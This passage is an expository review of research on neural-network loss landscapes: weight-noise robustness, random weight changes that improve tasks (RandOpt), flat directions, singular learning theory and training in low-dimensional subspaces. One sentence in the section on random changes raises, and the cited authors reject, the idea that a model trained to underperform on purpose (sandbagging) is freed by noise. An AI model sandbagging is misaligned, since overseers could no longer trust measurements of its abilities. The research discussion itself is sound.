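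These results also bear on further training, which doesn't move the weights at random. With enough original training data, AdamW's models learned new tasks with less forgetting than Muon's. On a set of math questions, AdamW overtook Muon at about 320 training tokens per weight for 30-million-weight models and at 10 for 600-million-weight models. Li and colleagues cite a 2025 finding by Springer and others that models whose loss rises more under Gaussian noise also degrade more under further training. A model's sensitivity to random noise can therefore help predict how much non-random changes will harm it.

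### When wrong outputs become inputs

All these calculations hold the inputs fixed, but most language models generate text one token at a time and read each token back as input for the next. If noise changes one token, the model generates the rest of the text from a different input. Small error rates also add up over a long answer. If each token has an independent 0.1% chance of changing, a 500-token answer has only a 61% chance of containing no change.

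Diffusion language models start from a sequence of masked positions and fill it in over several rounds, usually beginning with the tokens they are most confident about. *Beyond Autoregression* (Feng, Ye and colleagues, 2026) compared them with autoregressive models under noise proportional to each weight, to test how well both would run on analog chips. These chips multiply inside the memory that holds the weights, which introduces small errors. The noise stayed the same throughout each answer, as it would on a chip with fixed manufacturing errors.

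Adding noise of 15% of each weight lowered the accuracy of the autoregressive Llama-3-8B on GSM8K, a set of school math problems, from 74.8% to 51.2%, and that of LLaDA-8B, a diffusion model of similar size, from 70.2% to 62.8%. The models had different training data and prompts, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the generation method. Feng and colleagues also trained smaller models of both kinds under matched conditions. At 125 million weights, the same noise raised the loss by 0.75% for the autoregressive model and 0.19% for the diffusion model.

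Across three model sizes, the diffusion models tolerated 1.4 to 3 times as much noise. Feng and colleagues call the thresholds behind these figures provisional. The chips performed only the large matrix multiplications inside the network, while ordinary digital hardware did the rest.

Drawing new noise in every round gave no systematic advantage over keeping the same noise, so the results don't support the idea that repeated rounds help by averaging out separate errors. Timing mattered more. When Feng and colleagues forced a diffusion model with 45 million weights to settle a token in the first round, 83.5% of the later tokens differed from those of the comparison run. When they waited until round 8, 26.5% differed. They acknowledge that this supports a role for timing but doesn't rule out other causes.

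The correct token's lead helps explain the benefit of waiting. As more of the correct surrounding text became available, this lead grew by more than the noise reduced it. Random surrounding text removed almost all of the lead, so the benefit depends on the other tokens being reasonable.

Increasing the number of rounds from 64 to 512 made LLaDA-8B more robust but slower. Its relative loss of accuracy fell from 40.4% to 3.9%, while the time per answer rose from 0.73 to 5.58 seconds. The parameter Jacobian on fixed text doesn't capture this effect, because it doesn't describe what happens after a changed token becomes part of the input.

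### Random changes that improve a task

Results in *Neural Thickets* (Gan and Isola, 2026) seem to contradict the prediction that random changes do little. Gan and Isola added Gaussian noise of σ = 0.005 to every weight of Qwen2.5 language models with 0.5 billion to 32 billion weights, and measured how often the noise improved a task score by at least a chosen amount. Such improvements were more frequent in larger models. Small models mostly got worse, while many random changes to large models made them better at a particular task. Gan and Isola call the region around a large model's weights a thicket of task experts.

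This noise is large, with a total length of about 110 in the smallest model and 890 in the largest. The noise level is 50 times the 0.0001 at which Piontkovskaia and Nikolenko found that curvature began to dominate the loss of Qwen2.5-0.5B, so the smallest model's poor results are unsurprising.

Even much smaller random weight changes should sometimes improve a task score. If the score changes smoothly with the weights and its gradient isn't zero, about half of all sufficiently small random changes improve it, because opposite weight changes have opposite first-order effects. The size and frequency of the gains are harder to explain. For some tasks, Gan and Isola found that most random changes raised accuracy.

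A weight change can help one task at the expense of another while barely changing the average loss. Suppose a model has one weight w and two tasks with losses (w − 1)² and (w + 1)². The average loss is lowest at w = 0, where both tasks have a loss of 1. Moving w to 0.1 lowers the first loss to 0.81 and raises the second to 1.21, but the average rises only to 1.01. Gan and Isola make the same point about random changes to language models, whose original training averages over many tasks.

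To see whether the gains were specific to particular tasks, they ranked 500 random changes on seven tasks in math, programming, writing and chemistry. Their measure of disagreement, 1 minus the average correlation between the rankings, increased with model size. A value near 1 means that a change's rank on one task barely predicts its rank on another. Changes that help one task don't necessarily harm the rest, since that would produce negative correlations. Chance errors in the scores would also push the measure toward 1, because they differ from task to task.

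Gan and Isola then used random weight changes in a method called RandOpt. It tries thousands of changes, scores each resulting model on a small set of examples, keeps the best 50 and takes a vote among their answers to each new question. RandOpt mostly matched or beat standard training methods given the same amount of training computation, but every answer required running 50 models.

On GSM8K, the method brought a 3-billion-weight Qwen model to 86.7%, but part of the gain was superficial. Correcting the format of answers that were already right contributed 19.0 percentage points, and solving problems the original model had got wrong contributed 12.3.

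Another possible explanation is that training has taught a model to perform below its ability (sandbagging) and noise disrupts this behavior. Gan and Isola consider this unlikely because the method also improved an OLMo base model whose public training data and recipe show no intentional sandbagging.

They reproduced the effect in a small network that predicts the next value of a curve, adding noise with σ = 0.002 to its weights. Before training, the noise hardly changed the predictions. After training on straight lines alone, the network predicted a straight test line almost perfectly, and the noisy copies all made much the same predictions. After training on several kinds of curve, the noisy copies continued the same line in many different ways. The effect of the same random noise therefore depends on what the network has learned.

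### The same gains from an unchanged model

Dufour, Gardès and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations*, reproduced the large gains but found that they don't require changing the weights. They kept the model fixed and added a random number to the score of every token in its vocabulary. Each set of random numbers stayed the same for all questions and all positions in the answer. They then selected the 50 sets that performed best on 200 examples and let the resulting versions vote, as RandOpt does.

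On MATH-500, a set of competition math problems, changing the scores raised the accuracy of OLMo-3-7B-Instruct from 63.3% to 81.3%. Random weight changes reached 74.7% with the same number of trials. In a larger comparison that followed the original procedure, the two methods were statistically indistinguishable on 22 of 28 combinations of model and task. Changing the scores did better on three of the other six and worse on three.

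The random numbers had a standard deviation of 2 for OLMo-3-7B-Instruct. A token that trails another by 2 points has a 24% chance of overtaking it, while one that trails by 10 has a 0.02% chance. The model's answers therefore vary mainly where the leading tokens have close scores.

Voting can use this variety to improve accuracy. If 40% of the versions give the right answer and no wrong answer is as common, the right answer wins. On Countdown, a puzzle about reaching a target number with arithmetic, the original OLMo model scored 66.6%, a vote among 50 random samples from the unchanged model scored 92.1%, and a vote among models with selected random weight changes scored 91.7%. Selection was more useful for weaker models, whose random samples were often too unreliable for a vote to help.

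Individual random weight changes had little effect on accuracy. On 200 new Countdown questions, the original model scored 67.7% and models with unselected random changes averaged 69.4%, a difference of about three questions. Selected models did hardly better, averaging 69.7%. The best single change gained 11 points on the examples used for selection but only 2.4 on new questions, so most of its apparent advantage was luck.

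The selected changes also had no detectable direction in common. They were as close to perpendicular to one another as unselected changes were, and a model with the average of the selected weights performed about as well as the original. Averaging 50 perpendicular changes of equal length gives a change only about one-seventh as long, but averaging doesn't shrink any component they share. If a shared direction had caused the selected models' gains, the averaged model should have kept much of the improvement.

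In most of these experiments, Dufour and colleagues added noise of σ = 0.001 to every weight, which makes a total change of length 84 in a model with 7 billion weights. Random changes of this size have little effect on average accuracy, but they alter enough individual answers to make a vote useful.

### A direct test of the linear approximation

Dufour and colleagues also tested whether the parameter Jacobian predicts the effect of these weight changes. For a random change σε, where ε has standard Gaussian entries, the scores on input x should change by approximately

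σJ(x)ε.

They computed this product exactly for OLMo-3-7B-Instruct on Countdown prompts followed by the original model's answers. At the positions where the real weight change altered the top token, they counted how often the linear prediction gave the same new token. The averages come from 32 random changes at each noise level.

| Noise σ on each weight | Changed tokens the linear prediction reproduces |
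|---|---|
| 0.00025 | 97.5% |
| 0.0005 | 94.7% |
| 0.001 | 89.7% |
| 0.002 | 75.9% |
| 0.004 | 47.2% |
| 0.006 | 25.3% |

For random weight noise with σ = 0.001, first-order effects explain most of the changes in the model's choices. The noise therefore moves the weights along enough active directions to alter those choices, even if nearly all the independent directions are flat. Changing only part of the network works almost as well as changing all of it, because a change anywhere in the network shifts the scores. On Countdown, changing any one component of the first layer block recovered at least 85% of the gain.

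Piontkovskaia and Nikolenko found that curvature dominates the loss at much lower noise, which is compatible with this result because they used a smaller model and measured the loss rather than the scores. Near a minimum, the loss has almost no slope, so even score changes that are linear in the weight changes raise it mainly through the second-order Gauss-Newton term.

The linear account has limits. If the Qwen models that Gan and Isola studied behave like OLMo, the table suggests that the linear prediction would reproduce only between a quarter and a half of the changed tokens at σ = 0.005, the value they used to map the neighborhoods of those models. The test also kept the text fixed, but in normal use one changed token can alter everything that follows. Similar accuracy doesn't make the two methods equivalent, because σJ(x)ε depends on the input and the random numbers added to the scores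 do not.

Dufour and colleagues don't rule out useful structure near the trained weights. Their language experiments use models with up to 7 billion weights, while Gan and Isola's measurements go up to 32 billion.

### How wide the useful regions are

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *On Potentiality and Actuality of Foundation Models*, offer an explanation that involves regions around a trained model. They argue that a small change is enough to make a model produce many behaviors it is already capable of, such as answering in a particular language. A random weight change should therefore produce a behavior more often if many different small changes can produce it.

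To measure these regions, they trained a constant vector for each layer. Adding these vectors to the model's hidden activations makes it show a chosen behavior. They then stretched, shrank and rotated the vectors. Across nine behaviors and 18 models, the vectors typically kept at least half their effect when scaled to between 0.61 and 1.86 times their original length, and when rotated by up to 50°.

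Next they tried 300 random weight changes at several noise levels, kept the 20 that did best on one set of examples, and tested those on another set. They count a change as an expert if it still improves the behavior on the second set. On GSM8K, they found experts in 12 of the 18 models, with an average of four among the 20 selected changes.

For the nine behaviors, wider regions were associated with a larger share of experts. In the eight models where the search found any experts, the Spearman correlation between width and the share of experts was 0.43 over 72 combinations of model and behavior. The search found no experts for the narrowest quarter of regions and at least one for 17% of the widest quarter.

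The link is indirect, because Gröger and colleagues measured the regions by changing hidden activations, while the search changed weights. The trained vectors also produced behaviors with wider regions more strongly, so the correlation may partly reflect how readily the model shows a behavior. Even in the widest quarter, 300 random changes produced no expert in 83% of cases.

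## Does it explain which networks training finds, and how they generalize?

The 2022 argument needs two more claims to explain training as well as robustness. The first is that training is more likely to end up at solutions with more flat directions, and the second is that those solutions do better on new data. Either claim could be true without the other. For example, flat solutions might be easy to find but do no better on new data.

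### Hebbar's tests on very small networks

According to *Information Loss --> Basin flatness*, a solution set with more dimensions should, all else being equal, have a larger basin of attraction, which is the region of weight space from which gradient descent leads to the set.

Hebbar tested this on networks with about 20 weights and four training examples. The dimension of the solution set and the complexity of the network's computation were both weak predictors of which solution training found.

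An update to the post reports that in further tests on tiny datasets, the more weights a network had, the less likely training was to find solutions with extra flat directions, beyond those that any network with more weights than examples must have. Hebbar guessed that additional weights also create many more of the less flat solutions. For example, suppose training reaches each flatter solution from ten times as much of weight space as each less flat one, but there are 1,000 less flat solutions for every flatter one. Training from a random start would then find a less flat solution about 99% of the time.

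The dimension of a solution set also doesn't determine how large a region of starting weights leads training to it. A lower-dimensional set can have a larger region, just as a single sinkhole on a hillside can collect water from more land than a long ditch.

Hebbar later wrote that the post as a whole had not held up well and that he may have published it too quickly. The tests were too small to show what happens in large networks, but they don't support using the number of flat directions to predict the outcome of training.

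### What a Bayesian learner prefers

Singular learning theory establishes a preference for degenerate solutions, but for a different kind of learner. A Bayesian learner doesn't follow a gradient. It gives every weight setting a prior probability and then multiplies that by the probability the setting assigns to the data. If the loss L is the average of minus the log probability over n examples, the multiplier is e^(−nL). For large n, the total probability of the region around a minimum with loss L₀ and learning coefficient q is then roughly proportional to

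C e^(−nL₀) / n^q,

where C is a constant for that region. (This is the case where the multiplicity m is 1.)

If two minima have the same loss, the region around the one with the lower coefficient q is more probable once the number of examples, n, is large enough. At an ordinary quadratic minimum, each extra flat direction lowers q by ½, which multiplies the region's probability by √n, or 100 for 10,000 examples. Hebbar's intuition therefore holds for a Bayesian learner with enough data, when the solutions being compared have equal loss.

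A commenter on *Why I stopped being into basin broadness* explains that when the losses differ, the learner trades fit against degeneracy. Suppose a simple solution has a coefficient of 2 and a complex one has a coefficient of 5, but the simple solution's loss is 0.01 higher. If the constants are equal, the simple solution is about 45,000 times as probable with 1,000 examples. With 2,300 examples the two are about equally probable, and with 10,000 the complex solution is far more probable.

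The constants can also matter a lot at realistic values of n. The earlier networks A and B have the same coefficient, but B's low-loss volume is about 10¹⁰ times smaller because its singular values are larger.

Unlike this learner, gradient descent starts from one point and moves downhill, so it may settle in the first good region it reaches without comparing that region with others. Adding the right amount of Gaussian noise to each step, and running for long enough, would make it sample from the Bayesian distribution. But the noise in ordinary training comes from the random choice of examples, and engineers stop training long before it could explore all the regions.

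The commenter agrees that real training isn't Bayesian, but says that empirical and mathematical evidence shows the Bayesian quantities are still highly relevant to it. The comment doesn't describe that evidence. The link between estimated coefficients and compressibility in the Pythia models doesn't show that training favors low coefficients over the alternatives, because it concerns models that training had already produced.

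Some skeptics also question whether the fine geometry near a minimum matters in practice. If it were essential, they argue, networks should have generalized worse as engineers moved to lower-precision numbers, and they doubt that this happened. But the theory doesn't require infinitely fine detail for any realistic number of examples n, because the Bayesian learner distinguishes losses only down to a difference of about 1/n.

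### Steep directions and the rest

Another way to study flat directions is to see which directions training uses. In *Gradient Descent Happens in a Tiny Subspace*, Gur-Ari, Roberts and Dyer (2018) measured how much of the loss gradient lay along the Hessian's directions of highest curvature, taking as many directions as there were classes. In image classifiers with ten classes, the share of the gradient's squared length in the top ten directions started small and soon rose close to 1. The subspace spanned by those ten directions then changed little, while that of the next ten kept changing.

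To first order, following only the steep part of such a gradient should lower the loss almost as much as following all of it. Gur-Ari and colleagues therefore suggested that learning may happen in a tiny, slowly changing subspace. They also analyzed a simplified two-class example in which the gradient always stays within two directions and the loss is exactly flat along all the others.

Six years later, Song, Ahn and Yun tested whether training could succeed in the steep directions alone (*Does SGD Really Happen in Tiny Subspaces?*, 2024). They trained two image classifiers and a small transformer with stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which computes each step from a random batch of examples. Once the part of the gradient in the steep directions averaged at least 95% of the gradient's length, they restricted all later steps either to the steep directions or to the rest, recomputing the steep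 directions at each step.

When training used only the steep part of each step, the loss stopped falling and eventually rose slowly. With only the rest of each step, the loss fell as well as in ordinary training, even though most of the step's length had been removed. Training wasn't nearly finished when the restriction began, so that can't explain the result. One of the image classifiers was then right on about 53% of its training examples, and the transformer on about 69%.

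Song and colleagues explain the result with a loss shaped like a narrow valley:

L(x, y) = ½(1000x² + y²).

At x = 0.01 and y = 0.5, the gradient is (10, 0.5), so it points almost entirely across the valley. But x accounts for only 0.05 of the total loss of 0.175. Moving along x alone can't bring the loss below 0.125, so to go lower, the weights have to move along y, the valley floor.

Random batches keep pushing the weights up the valley's sides. In the example, each step randomly uses L + 100xy or L − 100xy, which average to L. With a step size of 0.0001 and y at 0.5, the random term moves x by 0.005 in either direction, and the steep slope pushes it back. The movements along x largely cancel over many steps, while the much smaller movements along y add up. The first-order argument fails because it leaves out the noise and curvature that undo the gains across the valley.

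Song and colleagues supported this explanation by switching between random batches and the full dataset during training. When they used the full dataset at every step, the gradient almost immediately stopped pointing along the steep directions. It pointed along them again as soon as they switched back to random batches. Both kinds of training nevertheless followed nearly the same path. With larger steps, the gradient can point along the steep directions even without random batches, because the weights overshoot the valley floor and bounce between its sides. Training restricted to the steep directions failed in that case too.

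Song and colleagues also compared how far different training algorithms moved the transformer's weights, relative to the gradient, inside and outside the steep directions. The table shows averages over the first 1,000 steps on the full dataset. Momentum carries part of each step into the next, and Adam adapts the step size for each weight.

| Algorithm | Effective step size, steep directions | Effective step size, other directions |
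|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent | 0.010 | 0.010 |
| Gradient descent with momentum | 0.007 | 0.083 |
| Adam without momentum | 0.033 | 0.47 |
| Adam with momentum | 0.0004 | 2.7 |

Training was faster when steps outside the steep directions were larger. *BSFA* (2025) separately scaled the parts of each step inside and outside the steep directions, and found that the steep part mainly affected stability while the rest mainly affected speed. *Accelerating Neural Network Training Along Sharp and Flat Directions* (2025) reproduced the result of Song and colleagues, but found that training was often unstable at larger step sizes when the steep directions were left out from the start. The steep part may therefore help by keeping the weights near the valley floor.

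Experiments by Song and colleagues and by Belrose and Scherlis together suggest that much of the useful learning takes place in directions that are neither among the steepest nor flat. Many directions outside the ten steepest still affect the outputs, though more weakly, while a direction that is flat to first order on the training inputs contributes nothing to the gradient. Belrose and Scherlis restricted training to the bulk directions from their training Jacobian, along which training barely moves the weights. Training failed unless they included about 4,000 of the network's 4,810 directions, but it succeeded with about 300 of the directions along which training most strongly cancels shifts. Their bulk is therefore much closer to flat than the "rest" in the experiments of Song and colleagues.

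Song and colleagues studied the training loss on small datasets of 5,000 images or 1,000 sentences. They left the effect on performance with new data to later work.

### Training in a random subspace

Researchers can also confine training to directions chosen at random. They fix the starting weights θ₀ and a random matrix A with N rows and d columns, and set

θ = θ₀ + Az.

Training then adjusts only the d numbers in z, although all N weights can change. Chunyuan Li and others used this method in 2018 to measure how many dimensions a task needs. In *How many degrees of freedom do we need to train deep networks* (2021), Larsen, Fort and colleagues found that the chance that training succeeds jumps from near 0 to near 1 as d passes a threshold. In the networks they tested, this threshold was a small fraction of N.

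Many flat directions would explain such a low threshold. If a model is linear in its weights and the data impose r independent constraints, finding a solution in a random d-dimensional subspace means solving r equations in d unknowns. This is generally possible once d reaches r, however many weights the model has. A model with a million weights and 100 independent constraints would need about 100 random directions. *Formalizing the Intrinsic Dimension of Objective Landscapes* (2026) found a similar pattern in deep linear networks. Its theory gave a minimum of 20 dimensions, and training reached a loss near zero with 20 or 21, whether the network had one, two or three hidden layers.

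Most training only has to bring the loss below some target, so weak directions don't fully constrain the weights. Larsen and colleagues explain the threshold by the angular size of the low-loss region as seen from the starting weights. A stricter target shrinks this region and raises the threshold, while a starting point with lower loss reduces the threshold.

Cheng, Eslamian and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting When Random Low-Dimensional Reparameterizations Train Neural Networks*, tried to predict the threshold from the Hessian. If the loss is quadratic, the minimum is a distance R from the start and the final loss may exceed the minimum by ε, a cautious estimate is

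d ≈ Σᵢ λᵢ / (λᵢ + 2ε/R²).

This is the earlier effective parameter count with the prior's variance s² replaced by R²/2.

The estimate is cautious because it leaves out the direction from the starting weights to the minimum. Moving the same distance raises the loss more along a steep direction than along a weak one, so the subspace has to match the distance along steep directions more accurately. Cheng and colleagues developed a second formula that includes the direction to the minimum. In tests on artificial quadratic losses, changing only this direction changed the threshold by up to a factor of 37.

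For six quadratic models built from the curvature of trained networks, the second formula predicted every threshold to within 0.91%. Training the actual networks in random subspaces gave quite different thresholds. The table compares the two sets of thresholds for networks that started from random weights.

| Network | Weights | Predicted threshold | Measured in quadratic model | Measured in actual training |
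|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small digit classifier | 6,634 | 1,480 | 1,478 | 939–1,195 |
| Small convolutional image classifier | 19,466 | 435 | 431 | 3,072–6,144 |

The ranges in the last column cover different ways of constructing the random subspace, so the comparison with the quadratic models isn't exact. Still, the first network needed fewer dimensions than its quadratic model, and the second needed at least seven times as many. The formula also requires the solution's location, which Cheng and colleagues took from a completed run of ordinary training in these tests. The close agreement therefore doesn't show that they could have predicted the threshold in advance.

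The threshold also depends on the training procedure. For the convolutional classifier, SGD with momentum needed 1.6 to 2 times as many dimensions as AdamW. For ResNet-18, an image classifier with 11 million weights, about 6,000 dimensions were enough to reach the original target loss on CIFAR-10. But when Cheng and colleagues retrained the full network with a procedure closer to the one they used for the subspaces, it reached a lower loss that no number of dimensions in the original test could match. In a separate comparison with matched training, about a million dimensions gave 90.33% accuracy on new images, and the full network gave 89.95%.

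Training can succeed even when restricted to a small random subspace of the weights, which supports the view that low-loss regions are wide in most directions. But this doesn't show that ordinary training, which can move the weights in any direction, tends to find the widest of those regions.

### Flatness and performance on new data

Singular learning theory also connects degeneracy to generalization for Bayesian learners, which average their predictions over all weight settings according to their probability. Under standard conditions, such a learner's expected loss on new data exceeds the best possible loss by about q/n, where q is the learning coefficient and n is the number of training examples. With a coefficient of 5 and 1,000 examples, the excess is about 0.005. Ordinary training produces a single network, so the result doesn't carry over directly.

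For ordinary training, the evidence comes from comparing many networks. In *Taxonomizing local versus global structure in neural network loss landscapes* (2021), Yang, Hodgkinson and colleagues trained thousands of image and translation models, varying their size, the amount and quality of their data, and the noise in training. They measured flatness by the largest eigenvalue and the trace of the Hessian. They also looked for low-loss paths between separately trained networks and compared the networks' outputs.

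The most accurate networks were in flat regions, which supports a link between flatness and generalization. But these networks also had low-loss paths between them and gave similar outputs, and flatness alone was not enough to predict accuracy. In one set of ResNet-18 models trained on CIFAR-10, two groups had almost the same Hessian eigenvalues, yet the group without low-loss paths between its models was less accurate on new images.

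Some changes to training can make a network flatter but less accurate. Yang and colleagues found that networks trained with many wrong labels could be very flat and still generalize badly. They also cite earlier findings that weaker weight decay can reduce the Hessian's eigenvalues, although weight decay usually helps prevent overfitting. Training on deliberately distorted inputs can also make a network flatter while lowering its accuracy on ordinary inputs.

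Yang and colleagues suggest that researchers may have found a correlation between flatness and good performance in earlier studies because they mostly compared reasonably good models trained on reasonably good data. Flatness could then accompany good performance without causing it. The rescaling objection adds to this doubt, since rescaling a network's weights changes many measures of flatness without changing its predictions.

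Gur-Ari and colleagues found signs that the gradient concentrates in the few steep directions even when the labels are random, although somewhat less strongly. A network can only memorize random labels, because they contain no pattern that would help on new examples. Having few steep directions therefore can't by itself distinguish networks that generalize from networks that memorize.

Hebbar's small tests don't fit the simple account either. As he added weights, the networks' behavior on new inputs became more consistent across training runs, even though solutions with extra flat directions became rarer. The behavior looked natural to him, but he couldn't describe it with any simple circuit. He said he was quite confused, but suspected a connection with very wide networks and the neural tangent kernel.

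### Whether the argument uses any facts about networks

Spencer Becker-Kahn made a more general criticism in his comments on *Information Loss --> Basin flatness* and in later notes. He argued that the mathematics consists of standard facts about smooth functions, so he would be surprised if it led to a significant discovery about deep learning. The function θ₀ + θ₁x + θ₂ cos x, used earlier as a three-weight network, illustrates his point. It has a parameter Jacobian, a rank and a flat direction, but no layers or hidden units. Anyone fitting a curve with three coefficients could make the same calculations.

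An argument that applies to almost any smooth function can't explain what is special about neural networks. Becker-Kahn expected a successful argument to use substantial facts about them, such as random initialization, gradient descent or the structure of their layers.

He also doubted that low rank reveals much about the shape of the solution set. Any closed set, however irregular, is the set of zeros of some smooth function, so smoothness alone barely limits that shape. The theorem that gives a smooth surface of solutions when J has full rank also requires more weights than outputs, and he noted that with large datasets the outputs often outnumber the weights.

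Hebbar accepted the criticism of the written post. He replied that its mathematics was only groundwork for a claim about ReLU networks in an accompanying video, though he no longer held that claim in its exact form.

A stronger reply is that the causes of low rank depend on how networks work. An arbitrary smooth function needn't have low-dimensional activations, ReLU units that activate together, or the symmetries of attention heads.

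This reply explains why J might have low rank, but not why training would find a solution with lower rank or why that solution would generalize. Explaining those also requires facts about training and data. The account of noisy steps in a narrow valley is closer to what Becker-Kahn asked for, because it depends on how training moves the weights.

### Studying the kernel instead

*Why I stopped being into basin broadness* proposes studying the neural tangent kernel instead of the width of the low-loss region. According to the post, the parameter Jacobian is the part of the Hessian most relevant to generalization. The Hessian combines the Jacobian with derivatives of the loss with respect to the outputs, which mostly describe how far the outputs are from their targets.

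The kernel also contains information that no measure of width on the training inputs can provide. Compare two models with three weights each:

f(x; θ) = θ₀ + θ₁x + θ₂ cos x

g(x; θ) = θ₀ + θ₁x + θ₂ cos 2x.

On the training inputs 0 and 2π, both cosines equal 1, so the two models have the same J. They therefore have the same rank, singular values and flat direction, and the same low-loss region for any given loss and targets.

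When both targets are 1, gradient descent from zero weights brings both models to θ = (½, 0, ½), where they fit the training data perfectly. At the new input π, however, f predicts 0 and g predicts 1.

The kernel between the inputs 0 and π is 0 for f and 2 for g, so raising the output at 0 leaves f's output at π unchanged but raises g's by the same amount. Whether 0 or 1 is the better prediction at π depends on the task, so the kernel can show how a model extends its training data to new inputs, but not whether the extension is correct.

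These two models are linear in their weights, so their kernels stay fixed during training. A real network's kernel changes, so the initial kernel may predict the final outputs poorly. Using the final kernel instead does not explain how training produced that kernel.
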